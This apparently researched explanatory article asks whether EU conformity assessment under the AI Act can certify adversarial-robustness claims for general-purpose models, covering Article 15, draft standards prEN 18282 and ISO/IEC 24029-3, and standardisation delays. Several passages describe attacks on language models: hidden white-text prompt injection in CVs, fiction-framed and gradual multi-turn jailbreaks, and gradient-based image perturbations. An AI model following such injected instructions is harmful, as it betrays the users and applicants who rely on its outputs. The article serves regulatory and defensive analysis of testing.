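# Can product conformity assessment certify robustness claims for general-purpose AI models?

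## How European product law works and what the AI Act puts through it

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which the maker of a product shows, before selling it, that the product meets the legal requirements. In the European Union, makers of toys, lifts, medical devices, bicycle helmets and many other goods go through it before putting the CE mark on their products. In 2024 the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extended the procedure to certain AI products, and robustness is one of the properties their providers have to show. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Robustness is the ability to keep performing as intended when inputs or conditions change. Adversarial robustness is the ability to do so when someone changes them deliberately to make the system fail.

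Many AI products now run on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many distinct tasks and which other companies build into their own products. These models accept almost any text, and people keep finding wordings that make them ignore their instructions or produce what their developers trained them to refuse. Nobody can list those wordings in advance. Conformity assessment was developed for physical goods. Whether it can support a claim that a model, or a product containing one, withstands such wordings depends on what the procedure consists of and which AI products go through it. A general-purpose model by itself does not go through it.

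### The New Legislative Framework

The common rules for all these goods date from 2008 and are called the New Legislative Framework (NLF). According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), they came as a package of two acts. Decision No 768/2008/EC is a set of model provisions that lawmakers carry over into each law on a particular kind of product to keep the laws consistent. Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 covers accreditation, the official check that a testing body is competent. Manufacturers rarely deal with the Decision directly. A bicycle helmet maker, for instance, follows Regulation (EU) 2016/425 on personal protective equipment, which incorporates the Decision's provisions on declarations, marking and testing bodies.

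Lawmakers wrote that regulation in general terms. An annex contains the "essential requirements". The most important one for a helmet is that equipment that protects against impacts must absorb enough shock to prevent injury, at least up to the impact energy beyond which the device would have to be too large or too heavy to wear. The requirement gives no figures; those are in EN 1078, a European standard for cycling helmets. A laboratory first heats the helmets, chills them, or ages them with ultraviolet light and water. It then fits each helmet on a metal headform, drops it onto a flat anvil at about 5.4 metres per second and onto a kerb-shaped one at about 4.6, and measures the deceleration, which may not exceed 250 times the acceleration of gravity.

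EN 1078 is a harmonised standard, meaning that a European standards organisation wrote it at the Commission's request to give technical detail to a legal requirement. Once the reference of such a standard is published in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that they meet the requirements the standard covers unless the authorities can show otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it, perhaps because its design is unusual, has to show that its own tests address the legal requirement. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so the manufacturer remains responsible for any hazard the drafters left out.

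Once the manufacturer has the evidence, it draws up an EU declaration of conformity. A Council of the EU text on electronic paperwork describes this as a statement that the manufacturer has demonstrated that the essential requirements are met. The manufacturer then puts on the CE mark. No public authority has approved anything at this point. Afterwards, national market surveillance authorities take goods off the shelf, test them and order the withdrawal of those that fail.

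### The modules, and what one helmet can prove about the others

A product's risk determines how much outside scrutiny it gets before sale. The 2008 Decision sets out assessment procedures, called modules and lettered A to H, and each product law specifies which of them apply.

Module A, internal production control, involves no outside body. The manufacturer writes the technical documentation, analyses the risks, does the testing, keeps production in line with the documents and signs the declaration. The regulation on protective equipment prescribes this procedure for products that protect against minor risks, such as sunglasses and gardening gloves.

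A bicycle helmet has to go through module B, type examination, which is carried out by a notified body. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often commercial testing companies, that member states designate to assess conformity. The maker submits its documentation and specimens representative of its planned production. The notified body examines the design, checks the specimens against the documents, carries out the tests or has a laboratory do so, and issues a certificate, which for protective equipment lasts at most five years. If the maker later changes the type in a way that could affect its conformity, it needs further approval from the notified body.

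Module B covers only the type, so a second module must cover production. For helmets this is module C, under which the manufacturer ensures that each helmet matches the certified type. The law is stricter for equipment that protects against deadly risks, such as a climber's harness. It requires either random checks of finished products under the notified body's responsibility (module C2) or the notified body's approval and regular audits of the factory's quality system (module D). Other product laws use module F, in which the notified body tests every item or a random sample from each lot. Module H, full quality assurance, has no type examination. Instead, the notified body approves and audits a quality system covering design, production and final testing, and trusts that a company with such a system will make conforming products. A variant, H1, adds an examination of the design.

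Type examination assumes that a factory makes every unit of a product alike. A bicycle helmet's drop test, for example, crushes the foam liner, so the tested helmet cannot be used afterwards, and cyclists wear helmets that have not been tested. The certificate is evidence about their helmets only if those helmets match the tested one. Module F of the 2008 Decision makes this assumption explicit by requiring manufacturers who choose testing by sample to present their products in homogeneous lots. Modules C, D and F are all meant to keep the assumption true.

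The second assumption is that a few drops can represent all the falls cyclists will have. People in product testing rarely need to state it because the physics supports it. A liner that withstands an impact at 5.4 metres per second will generally withstand a gentler one on the same spot, and a helmet that passes both hot and cold will very probably pass at temperatures in between. The test designers could therefore choose severe cases and infer that the helmet would pass milder ones.

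For software, uniformity is the easier assumption to meet, because every copy of a given version of a model is identical, although the settings and surrounding software can differ between customers. The helmet test's scale from mild to severe does not carry over. There is no known way to order texts so that a language model that withstands the hardest will also withstand the rest, and an attacker can search for the exceptions.

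### Which AI products need an assessment

The AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, where a system is a complete AI product. One of the two ways a system can become high-risk is through its use. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive areas such as employment, education, credit and biometrics, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and exam scoring as examples. Providers can argue that a system in one of these areas is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, but they must document that judgement before putting the system on the market.

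The other high-risk category covers AI systems that are safety components of products already regulated by their own EU safety law, or are themselves such products, if that law requires a third-party assessment. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. Lawmakers narrowed this category in 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law), a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. An AI feature that only adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify, even inside a regulated product.

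The provider of a high-risk system must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, run a quality management system, compile technical documentation and complete the procedure that Article 43 assigns to the system. The provider then draws up the declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, as with the helmet. Article 43 assigns the procedures as follows.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Notified body | Rules apply from |
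|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | Internal control, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise an outside assessment of quality system and documentation | Only in the second case, or if the provider prefers it | 2 December 2027 |
| All other Annex III uses, such as hiring, education and credit | Internal control | None | 2 December 2027 |
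| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it | As the product's law provides | 2 August 2028 |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing.

The middle row covers most of the uses in Annex III, for which self-assessment always suffices. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17, its technical documentation against the requirements, and its design process and ongoing monitoring of the system against that documentation. This is effectively module A. A company that sells a CV-sorting tool can declare that the tool meets the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements even if nobody outside the company has attacked it or read the results of the company's own attempts to do so.

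The third-party assessment procedure in Annex VII of the Act resembles module H1. The notified body assesses the quality system and examines the technical documentation for the particular AI system. It can ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself, and as a last resort it can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters on a reasoned request. The notified body can therefore test a system's robustness directly. However, only a small group of providers must undergo this assessment, and biometrics providers can avoid it by fully applying the same harmonised standards they use to show conformity.

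The same holds for some AI inside regulated products. Under the 2026 recitals, a notified body does not always have to take part, even though the high-risk class covers only products whose law requires third-party assessment. If a product law lets the maker choose a procedure that relies on harmonised standards, the maker can still choose it after an AI system goes into the product. Article 43 then requires the maker to have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

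The European Parliament and Council of the EU also worried that there might be too few notified bodies. They created a single application for organisations seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law. They also let bodies already designated under a product law assess AI systems, on certain conditions, for 18 months after the amending regulation entered into force in 2026. That window closes by spring 2028, some months before the rules for AI in products begin to apply. Makers who seek assessment early can use these bodies, but those who wait for the deadline will need a body with full designation under the AI Act.

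If a provider substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, the system needs a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documentation at the first assessment.

### Faults and attackers in Article 15

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. In ordinary technical usage, robustness includes a model's resistance to hostile inputs, but the Act covers that under cybersecurity.

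Paragraph 4 covers robustness against unintended failures. A system must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise within it or in its surroundings, including through its interactions with people and other systems. The paragraph mentions remedies such as redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans. Providers of systems that keep learning must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs are reused as training data.

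Paragraph 5 treats deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. Systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control threats specific to AI: poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

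If a CV-sorting tool built on a language model ranks an applicant badly because the PDF has scrambled columns, paragraph 4 applies. If an applicant hides a line of white text in the document telling the model to rank them first, paragraph 5 applies. A recruiter with a valid account might also prompt the tool to reveal or use information that its provider had restricted. The recruiter is then an authorised user doing something unauthorised, and paragraph 5 does not settle whether such a person is an "unauthorised third party". This gap matters because a large share of attacks on language models come from the user.

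Neither paragraph sets a pass threshold. One requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", and the other requires only that measures against attacks be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. On this point Article 15 is no vaguer than the essential requirement for helmets, and the plan was again for standards to supply the figures. Providers must supply some figures in any case. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must give the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested and validated the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. The technical documentation must include the metrics and the signed and dated test reports. The Act therefore already requires providers of high-risk systems to make something like a robustness claim, but it does not specify what form the claim should take or how to measure robustness.

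A provider can also show conformity with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through a certificate under an EU cybersecurity certification scheme, where the scheme covers those requirements. Another route is the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. As the 2026 recitals restate the rule, a high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, in so far as the declaration of conformity covers them. Much then depends on whether an assessment that grew out of conventional software security covers adversarial inputs to a model. If the declaration omits them, the system should not be treated as compliant on that point, but someone has to notice the omission.

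A different part of the 2026 amendments, unrelated to conformity assessment, comes closer than Article 15 to describing an attacker. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that have another purpose but foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material, unless the provider has put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they are in line with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. The provider must account for foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". This is a rudimentary threat model, a statement of who attacks and with what access. It covers users who try clever wordings but not those who retrain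 the model.

### Where general-purpose models stand

Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose models separately, and none of the procedures described above apply to them. A model gets no CE mark, its provider signs no declaration of conformity, and no notified body examines it. This is because the Act distinguishes between models and systems. A model is a component that becomes part of an AI system when someone adds further elements, such as a user interface, and only a system can have the kind of intended purpose that makes it high-risk.

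All providers of general-purpose models have duties on copyright and training data. They must also keep technical documentation and inform the companies that build on the model, unless the model is free and open-source and carries no systemic risk. Article 55 adds obligations for providers of models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

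The Act therefore explicitly requires adversarial testing from the model provider, who needs no certificate, while the provider of a high-risk system, who must show conformity, has the more general duty of resilience in Article 15. The aims also differ, since testing under Article 55 is meant to find and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) may spend months testing whether a model will help make a biological weapon and never test whether white text in a CV can change a ranking. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, document the results and mitigate the risks, but it sets no threshold that the model must reach.

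Harmonised standards could give model providers a presumption of conformity too. But EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised in October 2026, records that the Commission has not yet asked for any. The Commission instead points providers to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no such presumption.

The model is still assessed indirectly, as a component of a high-risk system. Suppose a small company builds the CV-sorting tool on a large developer's language model, which it accesses over the internet. The small company is the provider of the high-risk system, so it has to show that the whole system meets Article 15. Yet most of the failures covered by paragraph 5 will occur inside a component that the company did not train, cannot inspect and may not be able to keep at a fixed version. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the company has to work out whether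 its own product has undergone a substantial modification.

Unless the open-source exemption applies, the Act requires a model's developer to give downstream companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs. How much this helps with robustness will depend on the contracts. The minimum list of information for downstream companies, in Annex XII, covers the model's architecture, input formats and training data, but not the results of adversarial tests. A description of the developer's red-teaming belongs in a separate file, which the developer must show on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. The provider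 that must vouch for the product's resistance to attack therefore has no clear right to the best evidence about it. In the biometric cases where a notified body takes part, the body may ask for model parameters that the provider has never had.

Oversight is simpler when one company makes both the model and the system. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider, with exceptions such as areas that have a specialised supervisor. A single authority can then compare the Article 55 test results with the Article 15 documentation, although the two sets of obligations remain separate.

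### The dates, and a framework under revision

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The later date applies to most medical devices with AI, according to *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. Lawmakers gave late standards as a main reason for the delay, along with slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. As of December 2026, no provider has had to complete a conformity assessment under Article 15, so any account of how the article works in practice is a forecast.

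The NLF itself may have changed by the time these dates arrive. The Council of the EU (2026) expected the Commission to present a "European Product Package" in the third quarter of 2026, and a European Parliament document (2026) gives the same timetable. The package would contain a European Product Act, merging a revised NLF with the rules on market surveillance, and a revised regulation on standardisation. The third quarter passed without a proposal. *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026) reported on a leaked draft on 10 September and gave 6 October as the release date. On 5 October the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, still described the reform as forthcoming. Whether the Commission kept to the 6 October date is unclear.

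Press accounts of the draft have little to do with AI. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) mentions liability for online marketplaces, a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement, all aimed at cheap imports. An idea from the wider discussion is more relevant to AI: EPRS considers it conceivable that the Commission will propose a general power to adopt common specifications as a standard provision of the NLF. The AI Act already contains such a power, as a fallback if standards for Article 15 fail to appear. Parliament and Council would have to agree to any proposal, and until they do, the 2008 modules remain the pattern for EU product law.

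## What the draft standards say about robustness and attacks

Providers of high-risk systems will look to harmonised standards for the figures that Article 15 omits. The European committee writing these standards has published a draft on cybersecurity, which covers deliberate attacks, but no draft of its robustness standard, which is meant to cover faults and errors. An international draft on statistical robustness tests partly fills this gap, since the committee may borrow from international standards.

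### Two missed deadlines and a shortened procedure

The Commission requests harmonised standards for AI from two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), whose members are the national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent them its first request on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The standards were due at the end of April 2025.

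In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The European Commission then replaced its request with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. Normally the national bodies comment and vote on a draft in a public enquiry, the committee works through the comments, and the national bodies vote again on the final text. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the boards allowed JTC 21's drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry and asked for small drafting groups of already active experts to finish the texts. CEN and CENELEC (2025) called the measure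 exceptional and temporary, and said that if a standard skipped the second vote, comments from the enquiry would go into its next version. The first edition could therefore include a test method that misses an important kind of attack, even if a national body had pointed out the omission during the enquiry.

By October 2026, JTC 21 had published one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management. Luxembourg's official list on the government website Portail Qualité still showed the risk management standard, prEN 18228, as under development. The Commission must assess a published standard before citing it in the Official Journal. The 2025 request, which expires on 28 February 2027, covers only high-risk AI systems, so there is still no standardisation request for general-purpose models.

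### What the Commission asked for

The Commission's request lists ten subjects and divides Article 15 among three of them. The accuracy standard has to support paragraph 3, the robustness standard paragraph 4 and the cybersecurity standard paragraph 5. Hostile inputs therefore belong in the cybersecurity standard, and a robustness standard could meet the request without mentioning attackers.

The Commission wrote much less about robustness than about accuracy. For accuracy, it asked for tools and metrics, where justified, to measure particular kinds of system against "suitably defined levels". It wrote two sentences on robustness, asking for specifications that cover everything in Article 15(4). For cybersecurity, it asked for the same coverage of Article 15(5) and required the drafters to take account of the Cyber Resilience Act. The robustness and cybersecurity passages don't mention metrics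 or levels. In a general instruction for all ten subjects, the Commission asked for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria", but only "where applicable".

Two other general instructions affect how much a standard can contain about attacks. One is that standards must reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice in the field and which need not include research still at an experimental stage. This rule is reasonable for most products, but attackers can use a new technique on language models the day it is published, while a test for it may take years to become accepted practice.

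The other instruction recognises that a standard cannot deal with every intended purpose separately, but requires it to offer at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards for the Act, argues that the planned standards are not yet this detailed.

### The robustness standard has been split off and restarted

JTC 21 originally planned to cover robustness in the second of two parts of prEN 18229, a series of draft European standards (prEN) titled "AI trustworthiness framework". The Serbian standards institute, ISS, closed a comment period on the text of that part on 6 January 2026. The committee has since divided the series into smaller parts, and the public catalogues show the following.

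| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject in the 2025 plan | Subject in the latest entries | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging | Submitted to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency, though one entry keeps the old title | Draft listed for January 2027 |
| 4 | None | Accuracy | Project begun 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
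| 5 | None | Robustness | Project begun 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

Human oversight, the remaining subject of the old Part 1, is presumably now Part 3.

Catalogue entries conflict on whether Part 2 covers robustness or transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework*, in the catalogue of the German standards institute DIN, still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" and announces an English draft for January 2027, which would put a robustness draft only weeks away. But its abstract describes a document about transparency and matches the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in another standards catalogue that titles Part 2 "Transparency". The German entry also has the same work item number as DIN's original entry for accuracy and robustness. Most likely, someone updated the abstract and left the old title in place. The January draft would then be about transparency,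 and robustness would be the subject of Part 5, for which DIN lists a start date and a project number but no text.

The Commission's request expires less than seven months after work on Part 5 began. The public enquiry alone took two months for the cybersecurity draft, so the Commission will probably have to extend the request again or replace it. If the standard is not ready when the rules for hiring and credit systems start to apply in December 2027, providers will have to use their own methods to show conformity with Article 15(4), unless the Commission adopts common specifications.

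### The cybersecurity draft

The draft that deals with attackers is prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). JTC 21 released it in May 2026, and the enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July, according to LSD's Lithuanian catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*.

The draft is about 55 pages long and is for sale. A free sample stops at page 13 and contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions. Only the titles of clauses 4 to 12, which include all the requirements, are public. Those clauses include the ones that matter most here: 11.5 on adversarial testing, 11.5.4 on "attacker knowledge assumptions", 11.8 on red-team testing and 11.9 on acceptance criteria.

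The titles still show the committee's approach. A provider first works out the circumstances in which its system operates, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant and selects measures. Clause 10 groups the measures by the threats in Article 15(5), from data poisoning to model flaws, with subclauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each threat. Clause 11 covers testing, including the events that trigger a test during the system's life, and Clause 12 covers documentation.

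The subclause on attacker knowledge presumably requires testers to state what they assume an attacker knows. Someone who has a model's parameters can calculate which changes to an input will do most damage, while someone who sees only the answers has to find them by trial and error. A product may therefore hold up well against an attacker who sees only its answers but fail quickly against one who has its parameters. No title mentions the attack budget (the attempts, time, money and computing power the attacker is assumed to use), although the subclause on test design may cover it.

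Clause 10.6, on threats to generative AI models "including LLMs" (large language models), begins on page 35 and the next clause begins on page 36, so it can be little more than a page long. It also lacks the five subclauses that the other threats have. The acceptance criteria can fill only part of page 39, because that page also contains the start of the preceding subclause and the whole of the next clause's opening section.

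A subclause this short could hardly contain pass marks for exam scoring, credit checks and face recognition. It more probably requires providers to set and justify their own criteria. The committee wrote in the scope that the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, but a criterion can be objective without containing a number. For example, it could require providers to have tested every threat they identified.

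The standard's introduction sets out four principles for applying it. The third allows a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the provider can justify them in its technical documentation. The fourth is that the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". The standard aims to reduce risk in a proportionate, evidence-based way. If the Commission cites it, authorities will have to presume that a product that follows it has an appropriate level of resilience, which is a weaker claim than that the product withstands attack.

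### How the draft defines an attack

The committee defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Its example is a noise pattern added to a picture to mislead an image recognition system. The committee adds in a note that adversarial attacks rely on such inputs.

Many attacks on language models don't fit this definition. A user who wants a chat model to ignore its instructions may write two pages of fiction in which a character explains the forbidden subject, or may approach the subject gradually over twenty harmless-looking messages. Neither attack is a slightly altered copy of a typical input. A provider that took the definition literally could test its product only with misspellings and stray characters, find no problem, and report that it had done adversarial testing.

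Other definitions in the same draft are wider. "Model evasion" covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. The committee also defines two kinds of prompt injection, an attack in which someone puts instructions into the material a model reads. The attacker either gives the instructions to the system as input (direct prompt injection) or hides them in data that the system processes later, such as a web page or the white text in a CV (indirect prompt injection). Clauses 10.6 and 11.5 determine whether providers must test for these attacks.

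The Commission has grounds to object if the narrow definition governs the testing clause. Article 15(5) refers to inputs designed to make a model err and does not require them to be close to normal inputs. The Commission's request prohibits standards from defining a term in a way that contradicts the intent of the Act, even if the Act does not define it. The committee could fix this by dropping the word "small" or by basing the testing clause on model evasion.

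The definitions also affect the case of the recruiter who misuses a valid account. Like the Act, the draft's introduction refers to "unauthorized third parties", which leaves open whether the recruiter counts. But the committee took its definition of an attack from an older information security standard, which includes any attempt to make "unauthorized use of an asset". The draft's definition of direct prompt injection likewise requires only that someone tries to influence the system contrary to its intended use. Under these definitions, the recruiter is an attacker. A standard cannot widen the Act, though, so a provider could still argue that its legal duty covers only attacks by outsiders.

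### Thresholds in the international draft

The most detailed public text on measuring robustness is in a series on neural networks from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Language models and most image recognition systems are neural networks. Part 1, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021), surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 covers mathematical proof. The draft of Part 3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, 8 December 2025), covers statistical methods.

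This draft has no legal effect in the EU. The Commission lets JTC 21 base harmonised standards on international ones that are compatible with the AI Act's purpose and definitions, so parts of the draft could end up in prEN 18229-5.

An assessment under the draft starts with the intended domain, the described set of inputs and conditions for which a system is meant to work. The draft's example is a speech recognition system for German as spoken in Germany. Its domain includes background noise and rare words but not Austrian German. The developer may also test the system on Austrian German but must report this separately as robustness outside the domain. The developer then specifies the perturbations the system should withstand, such as noise of a given strength, and sets a threshold for each. The draft requires testing each perturbation individually where possible, as well as testing meaningful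 combinations.

Three of the measures in the draft lead to a pass or a fail. The first is the performance drop, which is the difference between the system's performance under normal conditions and under perturbed ones. The system passes if the drop is below the threshold. Suppose the CV-sorting tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 91% of clean CVs and on 86% of CVs with scrambled columns. The drop is five percentage points, so the tool passes if its provider set the threshold at six.

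The tester can measure the failure rate without recruiters' judgements, by changing inputs in ways that should not affect the output and counting how often the output changes. The draft describes such tests for text, such as swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors or adding a random web address to a social media post. If the provider makes such changes to 2,000 CVs and 30 of them move from the shortlist to the rejected pile, the failure rate is 1.5%.

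The violation probability is an estimate of how likely a randomly perturbed input is to break a stated property, and the system passes if the estimate is below a critical value. It is meant for rare failures, which plain random testing is slow to find. A failure that occurs once in a million inputs will usually not show up in 100,000 tests. One technique the draft mentions, multi-level splitting, divides the search into stages. At each stage, the tester keeps the inputs that came closest to failing and generates variations of them for the next stage. If one input in ten gets through each of six stages, the estimated probability is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million, and the tester never has to find anything rarer than one in ten at any stage. The technique needs a score for how close an input came to failure. An image classifier's confidence in the correct label can serve as this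 score, but the tester would have to construct one for a chat model that either refuses a request or grants it.

The draft contains two further groups of measures, based on how well a model separates its data and on the geometry of its outputs. It advises using these only to compare models, never as an absolute assessment. It also acknowledges that, unlike some methods of proof, statistical estimates of violation probability are not "sound", meaning that they give no guarantee. However, statistical estimation can search much more widely and produce actual examples of failure.

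For all three pass-or-fail measures, the developer must set the threshold before the assessment and justify it by the task, the domain, the use and existing good practice. This prevents a company from seeing a result of 1.5% and then deciding that 2% was acceptable. However, a developer that set no threshold at the outset may set one during development, based on a baseline evaluation, so it knows roughly how well the system performs before it decides what counts as a pass.

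The draft contains no threshold values. Helmet makers all work to the same deceleration limit, set in EN 1078. But two makers of CV-sorting tools could both follow the ISO/IEC draft exactly and declare their tools robust, even if one permitted a failure rate of 1% and the other 5%. A buyer could compare the tools only if the makers had also used the same perturbations and similar data. The drafters could hardly have chosen one figure for every neural network, but a European standard could set figures for particular uses, and the Commission's request permits specifications for individual sectors.

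Under the procedure, after deployment the developer must regularly collect data representative of actual use and repeat the test against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. The developer should also check that a network still meets the thresholds after moving it to different hardware or less precise arithmetic. A small company whose product uses someone else's language model over the internet may not know when the model's developer makes such a change.

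### Adversarial robustness for images and for chat

The ISO/IEC draft has very little on attacks. Its clause on measuring adversarial robustness is one short paragraph. The measure is the misclassification rate of input samples "when subjected to a fixed maximum input perturbation", and the clause lists a few techniques for producing the perturbation.

For an image classifier this is a well-defined test. A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually from 0 to 255. Call the image x, its correct label y and the classifier f. The tester picks a maximum change ε, for example 8, and searches for changes δ that move no value by more than ε but make f(x + δ) differ from y. People can barely see changes that small, so a stop sign is still recognisable as a stop sign and any other answer from the classifier is a mistake. The misclassification rate is the share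 of test images that the classifier gets wrong after the search.

The draft names two standard search methods. The fast gradient sign method uses the classifier's parameters to calculate whether raising or lowering each value would increase the error, then moves every value by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings any value that has moved further than ε back to that limit. Either method can overlook a harmful change that a better search would find, so if 520 of 1,000 images end up with the wrong label, the classifier is vulnerable on at least 520 of them.

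The test suits a standard because ε defines fairly precisely what the attacker may do. Laboratories that use the same images, limit and search will get similar results, which they can use to rank classifiers. The test does not cover an attacker who puts a sticker on the stop sign, since the sticker changes some pixels by much more than 8.

With a chat model, the size of a change to the input does not determine its effect on the correct answer. Inserting the word "not" into a request is a tiny edit that may reverse what the model ought to do, while translating the request into Finnish changes every word and should make no difference. A limit on the number of altered characters would therefore allow some changes that legitimately call for a new answer and leave out many of the attacks people really use. Attackers also have no reason to stay close to an existing text, since they can write a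 prompt from scratch.

A chat model also doesn't misclassify inputs in the ordinary sense. An image has one correct label, which the tester knows in advance, but a question about household chemicals has countless acceptable answers and some dangerous ones. A person or another model has to judge whether a given answer is acceptable or dangerous, so the result depends on the judge as well as on the model under test.

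The search methods are a smaller obstacle. Both change numbers in small steps, but text consists of separate units that a tester can only swap for others. Researchers have adapted gradient-based search to text, but it requires the model's parameters, which a company that pays to use the model over the internet does not have.

Products that use a language model for a narrow decision are an intermediate case. For the CV-sorting tool, a tester could allow up to 50 hidden words in each CV and count how often they move an applicant onto the shortlist. The correct result is known, because hidden text should never help, and other laboratories can use the same limit. This is close to what the ISO/IEC paragraph describes. The test result would hold only for up to 50 words and for the search that the tester used, though an applicant could hide 500.

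### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Since the Act leaves so much to the standards, it matters who writes them and whether outsiders can follow the work. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. The group had earlier found that 54 of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%, while civil society accounted for 9% (Euronews, 2025). Engineers at large AI companies know a great deal about attacks on their models, but their employers would have to meet any threshold the committee set.

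The complainant wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, have consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. It argued that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the people drafting them should work as openly as other lawmakers.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standard-setting as a private, market-driven activity over which it has limited control. Seven of its officials were attending JTC 21's meetings as observers at the time, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission told the complainant that the department concerned held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Before citing a finished standard, the Commission will check whether it gives the protection the Act requires and complies with the request,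 but it said it may not otherwise interfere in the technical content. On this account, the Commission could decline to cite prEN 18282 because of the words "small perturbation", but could not rewrite the definition.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the summary of the decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had meaningfully reviewed their work and was trying to involve civil society more. She still made several suggestions for greater transparency, which her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions are not binding, and they ask the Commission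 to encourage changes at organisations it does not run.

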